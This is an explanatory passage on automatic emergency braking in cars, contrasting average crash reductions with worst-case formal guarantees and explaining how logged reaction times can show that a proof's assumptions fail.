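Halving rear-end crashes is an excellent result for a driver-assistance system, but it is an average over all drivers, roads and weather. A worst-case guarantee has to hold in every case within its bounds, including combinations of conditions that do not appear in the data. If half the crashes still happen, either the systems do not guarantee a stop or those crashes fall outside the conditions under which they guarantee one.

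A proof doesn't show how often the situations it leaves out will occur. The example proof covers a car that approaches a stationary crate within certain bounds. It doesn't give the share of journeys on which a crate lands closer than the smallest permitted gap, the tyres are too worn, or another driver hits the car from behind. Cars using the same proven check could therefore crash rarely in a dry region with light traffic and often on icy, crowded roads. The check could even raise the crash rate if its sudden stops caused enough rear-end collisions.

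To predict the crash rate, the manufacturer needs to know how often each assumption fails and how often that failure leads to a crash. It can measure some of this long before a crash happens. The car can record its reaction time on every cycle, and a single logged time of 0.62 seconds shows that the 0.60-second budget is wrong, even if the road ahead was empty.
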